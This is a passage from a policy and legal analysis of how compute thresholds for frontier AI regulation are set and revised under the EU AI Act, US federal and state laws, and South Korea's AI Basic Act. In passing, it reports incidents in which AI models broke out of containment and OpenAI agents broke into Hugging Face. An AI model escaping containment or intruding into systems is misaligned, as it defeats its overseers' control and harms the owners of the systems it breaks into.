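Under the exemption, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had to judge which open model was the most capable and how much compute it would take to match it. The exemption therefore did not raise the 10^26 threshold fully automatically, although Transformer, which examined a draft, described it that way in *new ai export controls have leaked*. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the Bureau for a decision. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn also expected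 the Bureau to raise the 10^26 figure itself over time by amending the regulations.

Converting capability into compute brought back a problem that frontier-relative rules are supposed to avoid. The Bureau noted that closed developers had private methods that got more capability from the same compute. Suppose the best open model used 4 × 10^26 operations, and a closed developer could match it with 2 × 10^26. The number of operations "needed" could be either figure, so a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would be exempt if the threshold were the higher figure and controlled if it were the lower one. As methods improved, matching the same open model would take fewer operations, so the threshold could drop between open releases and bring closed models back under control.

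Developers could add training to a published model without losing its exemption, up to a second limit of 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of Copen, whichever was higher. The National Law Review gives the fixed amount as 2.5 × 10^25. Under the Bureau's figure of 2 × 10^25, the percentage would have set the limit once Copen passed 8 × 10^25.

The design also let any developer in the world loosen the American rule by publishing a strong enough model. SiliconANGLE describes Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the largest open-weight model in the world. Under the framework, a release like that could have freed American closed models of equal or lesser ability from export licensing. This fits the rule's logic, because controlling those models would achieve little once one at least as capable was public. But an American company planning a data center abroad would have had to guess what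 its Chinese competitors were about to publish.

In May 2025, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the framework before companies had to comply, so no exporter ever had to prove its model was weaker than the best open one. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

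## What has the European Union done with its power to revise the threshold?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law, but as of early December 2026 it had not changed the number the legislature chose in 2024. France asked for an update in January 2025. Germany, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code and a study for the Commission's research centre have since called for a change too. A likely reason for the delay is that the law gives grounds for both raising and lowering the threshold and leaves the Commission to weigh them. The procedure takes only a few months, so it does not explain the delay.

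### A duty without a deadline

The power comes from Article 51(3) of the AI Act, under which the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51(3) gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that may call for a change, but the list is not exhaustive.

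Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" update the threshold "when necessary". This makes updating a duty, but sets no date and leaves the Commission to judge when the duty arises. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, contains one provision that is stricter than this and one that is looser. The Commission must adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product safety law by 2 August 2027. It "is empowered" to adopt them on the list of codes for bodies that certify AI systems, but may choose not to.

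The Commission can revise the "thresholds" in paragraphs 1 and 2, although only paragraph 2 contains a number. Under paragraph 1, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it meets the first condition. Changing the number would therefore change which developers' models are presumed to meet that condition, but not the definition of the class. The Commission may also "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so it could use a delegated act to add measures of capability without changing the number.

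Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, calls 10^25 an "initial" threshold that should change over time to reflect technological and industrial developments. It also asks the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to consult scientists, industry and civil society. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but this one is strong evidence that the legislature did not expect the initial figure to last.

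### Which way the two grounds point

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so "algorithmic improvements" do not necessarily call for a lower threshold. Suppose the most advanced model took 10^26 FLOP to train. Over the next year, every developer's methods become three times as efficient and the largest training run grows fivefold. Matching the old model would then take only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but matching the new most advanced model would take 5 × 10^26. To keep pace with the most advanced models, the Commission would have to raise the threshold fivefold, even though algorithms had improved.

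Efficiency gains are a reason for a lower threshold when only some developers make them. If one company can match the new leader with a fifth of the compute, the threshold has to stay at about 10^26 to cover that company's model.

Hardware efficiency is the odder of the two grounds for revising the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspected a misunderstanding, but it makes some sense as a reason to raise the threshold. Better chips make large training runs cheaper, and developers who spend the savings on even larger runs raise the amount of compute used at the frontier.

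| Development | Threshold that follows a fixed ability | Threshold that follows the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| All developers adopt better methods | Lower | No change |
| Some developers become far more efficient than others | Lower | Lower, to include them |
| Chips perform more operations per dollar | No change | Raise, if developers train larger models |

The second row describes late 2026 fairly well. The threshold has to be below 10^26 FLOP for the presumption to cover all the Claude models that advanced the frontier, and not only GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's disclosure does not show how far below.

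Several common arguments for raising the threshold have little support in the text because they do not concern changes in the state of the art. Governments want to spare local companies, and Erben and colleagues also consider the regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with AI. The Commission could still argue that the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models, since a growing number exceed 10^25 FLOP. It would need to make that case in the delegated act itself, because a court could annul an act that pursued some other aim.

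### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to give the Commission this kind of power, and Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The Commission normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
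2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council.
3. Parliament and Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can block the act but cannot rewrite it.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say that they will not object.

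Once a draft is ready, these steps would ordinarily take at least four months, or about seven if Parliament or Council extended the objection period. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows 1.7-fold in four months and 2.6-fold in seven. The Commission would therefore have to set the threshold for the models it expected to exist when the act took effect. Article 97 has no emergency procedure for a sudden jump in efficiency. The legislature could shorten the objection period to two months, with a possible extension of two more, as in the EU's machinery rules.

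The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The power is then automatically renewed for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time.

Article 290 also bars the legislature from delegating the "essential elements" of a law. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that only the legislature can make rules that require political choices, such as how to weigh conflicting interests. An ordinary change to the threshold should pass this test, because Article 51(3) expressly allows it and the threshold creates only a presumption.

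A very large change might fail that test. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. If the Commission lowered the systemic-risk threshold to that level, it would presume nearly every general-purpose model to be a systemic-risk model. That would erase the distinction between the two classes, which was one of the legislature's main political choices. A threshold far above the largest training run would have a similar effect, because the presumption would then cover no models.

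### Could the Commission adopt a formula?

No court has ruled on whether the Commission could replace 10^25 with a self-updating threshold. The wording gives some support for doing so, since a power to amend "thresholds" does not clearly require a fixed number. A threshold set as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run would also suit the aim of reflecting the state of the art.

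An index of algorithmic progress would fit less well. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and halved every eight months would reach 10^23 in about four and a half years, which would create the problem with the two classes of model even though nobody had decided to merge them. A minimum threshold would prevent that, but the index would still track the compute needed for a fixed level of ability, while the Act's definition tracks the most advanced models.

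Both kinds of formula would also weaken the control that Article 290 gives to Parliament and Council. Parliament and Council could object to the formula once, within three to six months, but not to the numbers it later produced. If they revoked the Commission's power, the formula would still apply until the Commission repealed it or the legislature passed a new law, because Article 97 keeps existing delegated acts in force after a revocation. The phrase "when necessary" is another argument against a formula, because it seems to require a judgment each time the threshold changes.

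The source of the data could cause another legal problem. Since its *Meroni* ruling in 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how far EU institutions can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. If the formula used a private research group's estimate of algorithmic progress, the group's choice of method would determine which companies had legal duties. The formula would be easier to defend if the AI Office calculated the estimate itself from figures that developers must report.

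A fixed schedule carries the least legal risk. The Commission could adopt one delegated act that sets a different threshold for each of the next three years, and Parliament and the Council would see every threshold before deciding whether to object. If the forecast behind the schedule proved wrong, the Commission could revise the schedule with another act. A schedule would adapt somewhat more slowly than a formula, but developers would know the thresholds years ahead.

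### Could a court force the Commission to act?

Under Article 265 of the same treaty, a member state, Parliament or the Council can sue the Commission for failing to do something the law requires. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. Companies and campaign groups would find it harder to sue, because the missing act would have to concern them directly.

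Sweden won a case of this kind against the Commission in 2015. A law on pest-control chemicals had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013, with criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones. The EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing that date. The Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017.

A claimant would have a weaker case over the compute threshold, mainly because Article 51(3) contains no date. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission may decide when to adopt secondary measures if the basic law sets no date. The claimant would also have to convince a court that a change had become necessary, and the Commission could reply that some evidence favors a higher number and some a lower one. France might sue for a higher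 threshold and a safety-minded government for a lower one, and each could cite part of the text.

The Commission's discretion still has limits. If the largest training runs reached 10^28 FLOP and hundreds of ordinary models exceeded 10^25, it would be hard to argue that the 10^25 threshold still reflected the state of the art. A court could then declare that the Commission had failed to act, but the Commission would choose the new threshold.

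### The calls for change in 2025

Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported in January that the French government had asked for a new threshold by 2 August, the day the rules for general-purpose models would start to apply. That left a little over six months, enough for a delegated act if the Commission had begun at once.

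DeepSeek's success that winter complicated the matter. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law for *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that developers had probably trained large numbers of models with more compute than the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less. He repeated the recital's point that the threshold should change over time, but did not say in which direction.

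According to Out-Law, a higher threshold would fit the political climate at the time. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had said that the Act's rules for general-purpose models were among the regulations holding back innovation in Europe. US Vice President JD Vance had called the EU's approach paralyzing, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape. A lower threshold would instead have reflected the likelihood that DeepSeek's methods would spread.

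In July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The independent experts who had chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* added their own statement. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and had repeatedly told the AI Office about this assumption. They wrote that the threshold may have been right when it covered a handful of models, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years.

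This mismatch also affects companies. If the threshold also covers those well behind the frontier, they face continuous risk assessment and a detailed safety framework, which the chairs designed for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chairs urged the Commission to use the tools it had, including a new threshold, a fast way for developers to contest the presumption, and measures other than compute. They also wanted it to state as an enforcement priority that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The Commission could make that statement without a delegated act, but doing so would not change who is legally covered.

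At the end of that month, the Commission appeared close to making a proposal. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law because it could revise the threshold by itself.

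### The JRC study's advice

The most specific proposal came from Erben and colleagues, who recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, though they said it may be reasonable if the goal is to cover a broader range of models. Their study is advice from outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position.

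The new threshold of 10^26 would not have immediately met the study's goal of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Going by the April 2025 count of two public models and Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, it would have covered too few models at first, about the intended number for part of 2026, and then too many.

The study gives two answers on how to change the threshold later. Its summary recommends that the regulator review the threshold twice a year, looking at the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence about efficiency. It also mentions ongoing assessment, mostly as a way to call an extra review. The chapter on setting the threshold instead makes ongoing assessment the main approach, because a scheduled review might miss sudden changes.

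Article 51(3) limits the difference between twice-yearly reviews and continuous assessment, because the Commission needs a new delegated act for every change. If Parliament or Council used the full six months to consider an act, the next twice-yearly review would be due before the new number took effect. Continuous assessment would help the Commission decide when to start the procedure, but the threshold still could not change continuously. Under the present procedure, the Commission could realistically monitor frequently and change the threshold perhaps once a year.

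The study notes that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier. It would probably be different a year later too. If the Commission had adopted 10^26 in 2025, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would have been below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission would have had to establish by other means, such as a decision on each model, that those models belonged in the class.

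### No commitment in 2026

An internal Commission note from early February 2026, described by LexisNexis, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. It listed systemic-risk criteria among "de-prioritised" items, though it was unclear whether the Commission had dropped these for the year. These priorities are poorly matched, because a higher threshold would leave a larger number of capable models below it, and the Commission would then depend more on other criteria to find them.

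Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite a review and requests from experts and governments. Developers were expected to train tens of models above the threshold in the following months.

The legislature also left the threshold and the duty to update it unchanged when it amended the AI Act in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made dozens of amendments to the Act but none to Article 51. The new version of Article 97 still lists Article 51(3) among the delegated powers, with the same five-year term and objection period. This fits the Commission's wish to keep the threshold out of the simplification package. Parliament and Council looked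 again at the delegated powers but still gave the Commission no deadline for using this one.

A week later, on 2 August 2026, the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company that faces such a fine has a much stronger reason to argue that the threshold is out of date.

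The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, could provide the ongoing assessment that the JRC study favored. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and so far they have concentrated on more urgent problems. The panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment, and on 23 November it discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold, so the panel has taken no public position on it. However, the AI Office has invited members to suggest further topics.

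The threshold is also missing from the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) of the other two advisory bodies' November agendas. The AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, both heard updates on recent technological developments. The Forum's updates covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, all of which bear on whether 10^25 still reflects the state of the art. Uuk also reports that three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including how much compute they used. Without such checks, the Commission would have to base any new threshold partly on figures it could not confirm.

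Leaving the threshold at 10^25 is easier to defend now than it was in 2025. It almost certainly covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, as the chairs, France and Germany complained. But if it were raised to 10^26, the presumption would miss some of the most advanced models. The Commission has not publicly given this or any other reason for keeping the number. It could do so without a delegated act by publishing a short finding once or twice a year on whether a change is necessary, with the model counts and efficiency estimates behind it. Developers would then have some warning of the next change, and a court could review the Commission's reasons.

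## How do laws outside the European Union provide for changing the number?

South Korea's government can change its compute threshold by decree, without a vote in the legislature. American lawmakers have mostly moved away from that kind of power. The 2023 executive order and California's SB 1047 both let an agency reset the number, but President Trump revoked the order and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Under California's current law, SB 53, a state department only gives advice on the number.

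### Two agency powers that never produced a new number

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the 2023 order described in general terms the models that worried the government, then directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. The Department could therefore have changed the number or replaced training compute with another measure. It had to consult other parts of the government but did not need their approval. The order gave no criteria for choosing a number and called for updates "as needed on a regular basis", which left the timing to the Department.

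Because the order had interim figures, reporting did not have to wait for a rule. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the interim figures were never replaced.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have given the state's Government Operations Agency less freedom and a firmer timetable. The agency would have had to issue new compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It could have changed only two numbers in the legislature's definition, the 10^26 operations for training a new model and the 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning (further training of) an existing one. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the original numbers would have remained in force until it acted.

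The bill also required the thresholds to cover models that pose a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In setting them, the agency had to consider how much compute developers had used to train models reasonably likely to cause such harm, along with similar federal thresholds and comments from academics, industry and the open-source community. If evaluators had found a dangerous model just above the threshold, the first criterion would have given the agency a reason to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

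Any regulation changing the number would have needed the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to state Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. Whoever appointed a member could have dismissed that member at will, so a governor who disagreed with the board could have removed a majority of it.

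The version of SB 1047 that both houses passed still contained the yearly reset, although Arnold and Bernardo later wrote that the final draft had lost its updating mechanism except for an inflation adjustment. That adjustment applied to a cost test, and the test would have considerably weakened the agency's power.

### How SB 1047's cost test would have worked

The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second part would have lowered the effective threshold as training became more efficient, without setting a formula. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would have covered models trained with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. No agency would have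 had to publish a new number, but developers would have had to predict their models' benchmark results before training.

After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced this clause with a minimum cost of $100 million. The rules now covered a model only if it met both the computing threshold and the cost threshold, so the cost threshold could only exclude models. *Legal Considerations* describes this as a reversal, from protecting against covering too few models in the future, as the May version did, to protecting against covering too many.

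The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2026, the state would have adjusted the $100 million each year using the California consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The cost test therefore worked like a second compute threshold:

T = K ÷ p

Here K is the minimum cost and p is the market price of one operation. Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations in the first year. If inflation is 3% a year and a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, T rises by about 53% a year and reaches 3.6 × 10^26 after three years. Without the inflation adjustment, it would still reach 3.3 × 10^26, so most of the increase comes from cheaper computation.

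The agency could have exempted more models by raising the compute threshold, but it could have done little to cover more by lowering it, because it could not change the cost test. Even with a threshold of 10^25, a run of that size would still have been exempt because it costs only about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Only a new statute could have brought such a model under the rules.

Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The yearly reset could not have resolved that objection, because the cost test would have exempted cheap models whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

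### California now asks for advice

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, returned to defining a frontier model by a compute threshold alone. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update this definition and two others that determine which companies have duties. The legislature does not have to adopt the recommendations.

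An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee. By September, the committee's analysis described only guidance from the Department of Technology to the legislature. This change fits a wider pattern in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international measures up to June 2026. The most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled companies' existing practices became law.

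Lawyers and researchers disagree about which problem California's review is meant to solve. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, treats the review as a response to "scope creep", since cheaper computing and larger investments will bring more developers above the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead connects it to risky models below the threshold. Its example is DeepSeek's models, which used less than 10^26 FLOP but, according to US government testers, were much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

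The statute better supports Orrick's reading, at least in its statement of purpose. The department's definition must cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind it. The legislature also recognized that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that to "additional legislation". SB 1047, unlike SB 53, told its agency to base its updates on how dangerous models were.

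That does not mean the department should recommend a higher threshold. The frontier of development is not the same as the largest training run, and Anthropic has said that it trained some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. To cover the frontier, a definition would have to include those models, so the department would have to recommend a lower threshold or add a different test.

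The law makes a different test harder to recommend because the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, but a capability test or a rank among the largest runs would be hard to apply before training. An index that the state published once a year would do better, provided outsiders could reproduce the calculation.

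The department must also adopt the definition in any federal law or regulation, as far as it suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26 and never updated it, the department would have a legal reason to recommend keeping the same number in California. It could still recommend a different number if the federal one no longer identified frontier models.

### Has California recommended a change?

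The first report is due on January 1, 2027. In early August 2026, the state's register of agency reports (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed that deadline but no report. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California had to make.

The California Department of Technology has collected public comments on each of the three definitions. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it said it would count only comments submitted through its form before June 1, 2026. The deadline passed before the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before Anthropic disclosed in December how little compute many of its models had used, so the comments will not discuss either event. The department can still consider both, because the law tells it to assess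 recent evidence.

Even after a prompt recommendation, changing the law would take a long time. If the legislature received the report in January 2027 and passed a bill that year, the new number would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about 19 months after the department stopped accepting comments. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall about fivefold over those 19 months. The legislature could make the change take effect immediately only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

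California Governor Newsom has started a separate review of the state's AI safety laws. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, he asked for advice on placing independent auditors in AI laboratories, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and expanding the list of incidents that companies must report. The order does not list the compute threshold as a topic, but the advice can cover topics beyond those listed.

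The resulting recommendations could still make the threshold matter more. They include emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors, which the Governor of California announced in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). At present, a developer just below 10^26 FLOP avoids mainly paperwork. If the legislature applied the new powers only to frontier models as SB 53 defines them, that developer would also be exempt from shutdown orders. According to the announcement, the proposed baseline standards would apply more broadly, to all AI companies.

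### New York and Illinois share the number

New York's RAISE Act began with a definition closer to SB 1047's. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, it combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the minimum cost and the coverage of distilled models, and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same definition. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

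New York dropped distilled models, giving up one of the few ways to cover a capable model without lowering the threshold. It also dropped the cost test, so cheaper computation will not exempt any model that exceeds 10^26.

The shared definition makes compliance easier, because a developer can do one calculation for three states. But each state wrote the number into its own statute, so an update in California would not change the number in the other two. The definition also does not include a review, because California put the department's duty in a separate section. If California adopted 10^25 and the other two kept 10^26, a developer that wanted one set of procedures nationwide would have to follow California's number. Maldonado expects the definitions to diverge and would prefer Congress to prevent it.

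### South Korea leaves the number out of the statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies safety duties to AI systems whose total training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree rather than in the Act itself (Article 32). The government set that level at 10^26 FLOP. Developers whose systems reach it must identify and reduce risks throughout the systems' lives and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

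To change the number, the Ministry of Science and ICT would draft an amendment to the decree and normally publish it for at least 40 days of comment. After a legal review, the draft would go to the cabinet and then to the president. The National Assembly would not vote on the amendment, but it could tell the ministry that the decree conflicted with the Act, or amend the Act to take back control of the number.

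This is faster than passing new legislation, and the rules are harder to revoke than the 2023 American order was, because a new president could not abolish the statute alone. A president who disliked the rules could still raise the number until no model reached it. Article 32 contains no criteria to prevent this and no deadline for reviewing an outdated number. Developers could therefore see the threshold stay the same for years or change within a few months.

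### Proposals in Congress

Congress can change a definition itself or authorize an agency to do so, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. They cite federal pesticide law, where Congress expressly let an agency define a term further. The main federal proposals on frontier AI all start from 10^26 operations but differ on whether an agency should have a role in changing that number.

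The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, puts the number in its definitions and has no clause for revising it. Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, would monitor trends in AI progress. Even if that monitoring showed that 10^26 was out of date, the definition would stay the same until Congress amended it.

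The draft instead uses an expiry date to make Congress revisit the rules. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, its transparency and audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than an advisory report does, because they cannot keep the rules by doing nothing. It is also riskier, because the requirements would lapse if members agreed that frontier developers needed oversight but could not agree on a new number.

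State updates might not fill the gap in the meantime. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. California's Department of Technology could still make recommendations, but a new state threshold would have little effect if federal law had overridden the duties attached to it. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a separate bill on audits and transparency reports, based on one part of the draft.

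The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered models by regulation, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

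A joint resolution, like an ordinary bill, needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, so the procedure would save little time once a proposal reached Congress. Its advantage is that experts would write the new definition and legislators would have a specific text to vote on. California's department could also offer the legislature draft wording, so the practical difference between the two systems may be small.

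Maldonado would give an agency more responsibility. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and to update it regularly. The definition would depend less on a number that algorithmic progress makes obsolete, but developers would find it harder to apply before training. Companies would also help write the definition that determines whether they have legal duties.

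The executive branch already uses a capability test for one purpose. In early June 2026, days before the House draft appeared, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The order has no compute threshold, and its scope depends on the National Security Agency's classified assessment of cyber capabilities. Officials can therefore respond to a capable small model without changing a regulation, but a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its next model will be covered. That uncertainty may be tolerable while participation is voluntary, but it would be much harder to defend if developers could be fined for misjudging whether a model was covered.

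### Who has to act before the number changes?

The clauses differ most in what happens when legislators do nothing. In the EU, the Commission's new number takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the old number remains until legislators vote to change it. The European rule makes the number easier to update but gives developers less confidence that it will last.

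The table sorts the instruments by how their number changes. It classifies New York, Illinois and the House draft by their definitions alone. It leaves out the 2026 executive order because the order has no number to revise.

| Type of clause | Instrument | Starting figure (operations) | Who can change it | Timetable | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | State legislature | None in the definition | Legislature or governor |
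| Fixed | Great American AI Act (House draft) | 10^26 | Congress | None in the definition | Either chamber or the president |
| Advisory review | California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Yearly advice from 2027 | Legislature or governor |
| Agency revision | 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Commerce Department | "As needed on a regular basis" | President |
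| Agency revision | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, plus a $100 million cost test | Government Operations Agency, for the compute figure only | Yearly from 2027 | Board of Frontier Models |
| Agency revision | South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | President and ministries, by decree | None | President; the National Assembly by amending the Act |
| Revision with legislative approval | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Secretary of Energy proposes, Congress approves | None | Either chamber or the president |

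## What limits American agencies that revise a threshold?

Courts can also block a new threshold, even when Congress has told an agency to choose it. Suppose a federal law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and lets the Commerce Department change it "to reflect technological developments". Two years later the Department cuts it to 10^25, and a developer that has just trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP sues. The developer could argue that Congress had no right to give the Department this choice, that the cut goes beyond what the law allows, or that the Department moved too hastily or explained itself badly. The first argument would probably fail, and the Department should worry most about the last.

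### May Congress hand over the choice?

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the non-delegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power on. But Congress may let an agency work out the details of a law if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts look for a general policy in the law and for limits on the agency's power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One of them let the president ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no criteria for a ban.

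The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Commission sets the rate every quarter. The law sets no maximum but requires the Commission to collect a "sufficient" amount. Six of the nine justices found that this was enough guidance, because "sufficient" also rules out collecting far more than the programs need.

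The fund's challengers also objected that the law describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the Commission may redefine as technology advances. The Court rejected this objection. If Congress had promised every home a landline, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The Commission could change which services it subsidized, but each had to meet the same criteria of being essential, affordable and already in wide use.

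The law in the example has no such criteria. It directs the Department to consider "technological developments" but sets no goal, and better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold while larger training runs are a reason to raise it. A court would read the phrase together with the rest of the law. If an opening section said the law's purpose was to keep models that can help build biological weapons under supervision, a fall in the compute needed to train them would clearly be a reason to lower the threshold. Even without such a section, the law might survive, since the Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates.

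Congress must give an agency more guidance when more is at stake. The Court expects very little for a narrow technical definition and much more for rules that affect the whole economy. A threshold that triggers a report is close to a technical definition, while one that decides who needs a license to train a model is closer to an economy-wide rule. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, all three main opinions in the case stress this proportionality, which lower courts may develop further.

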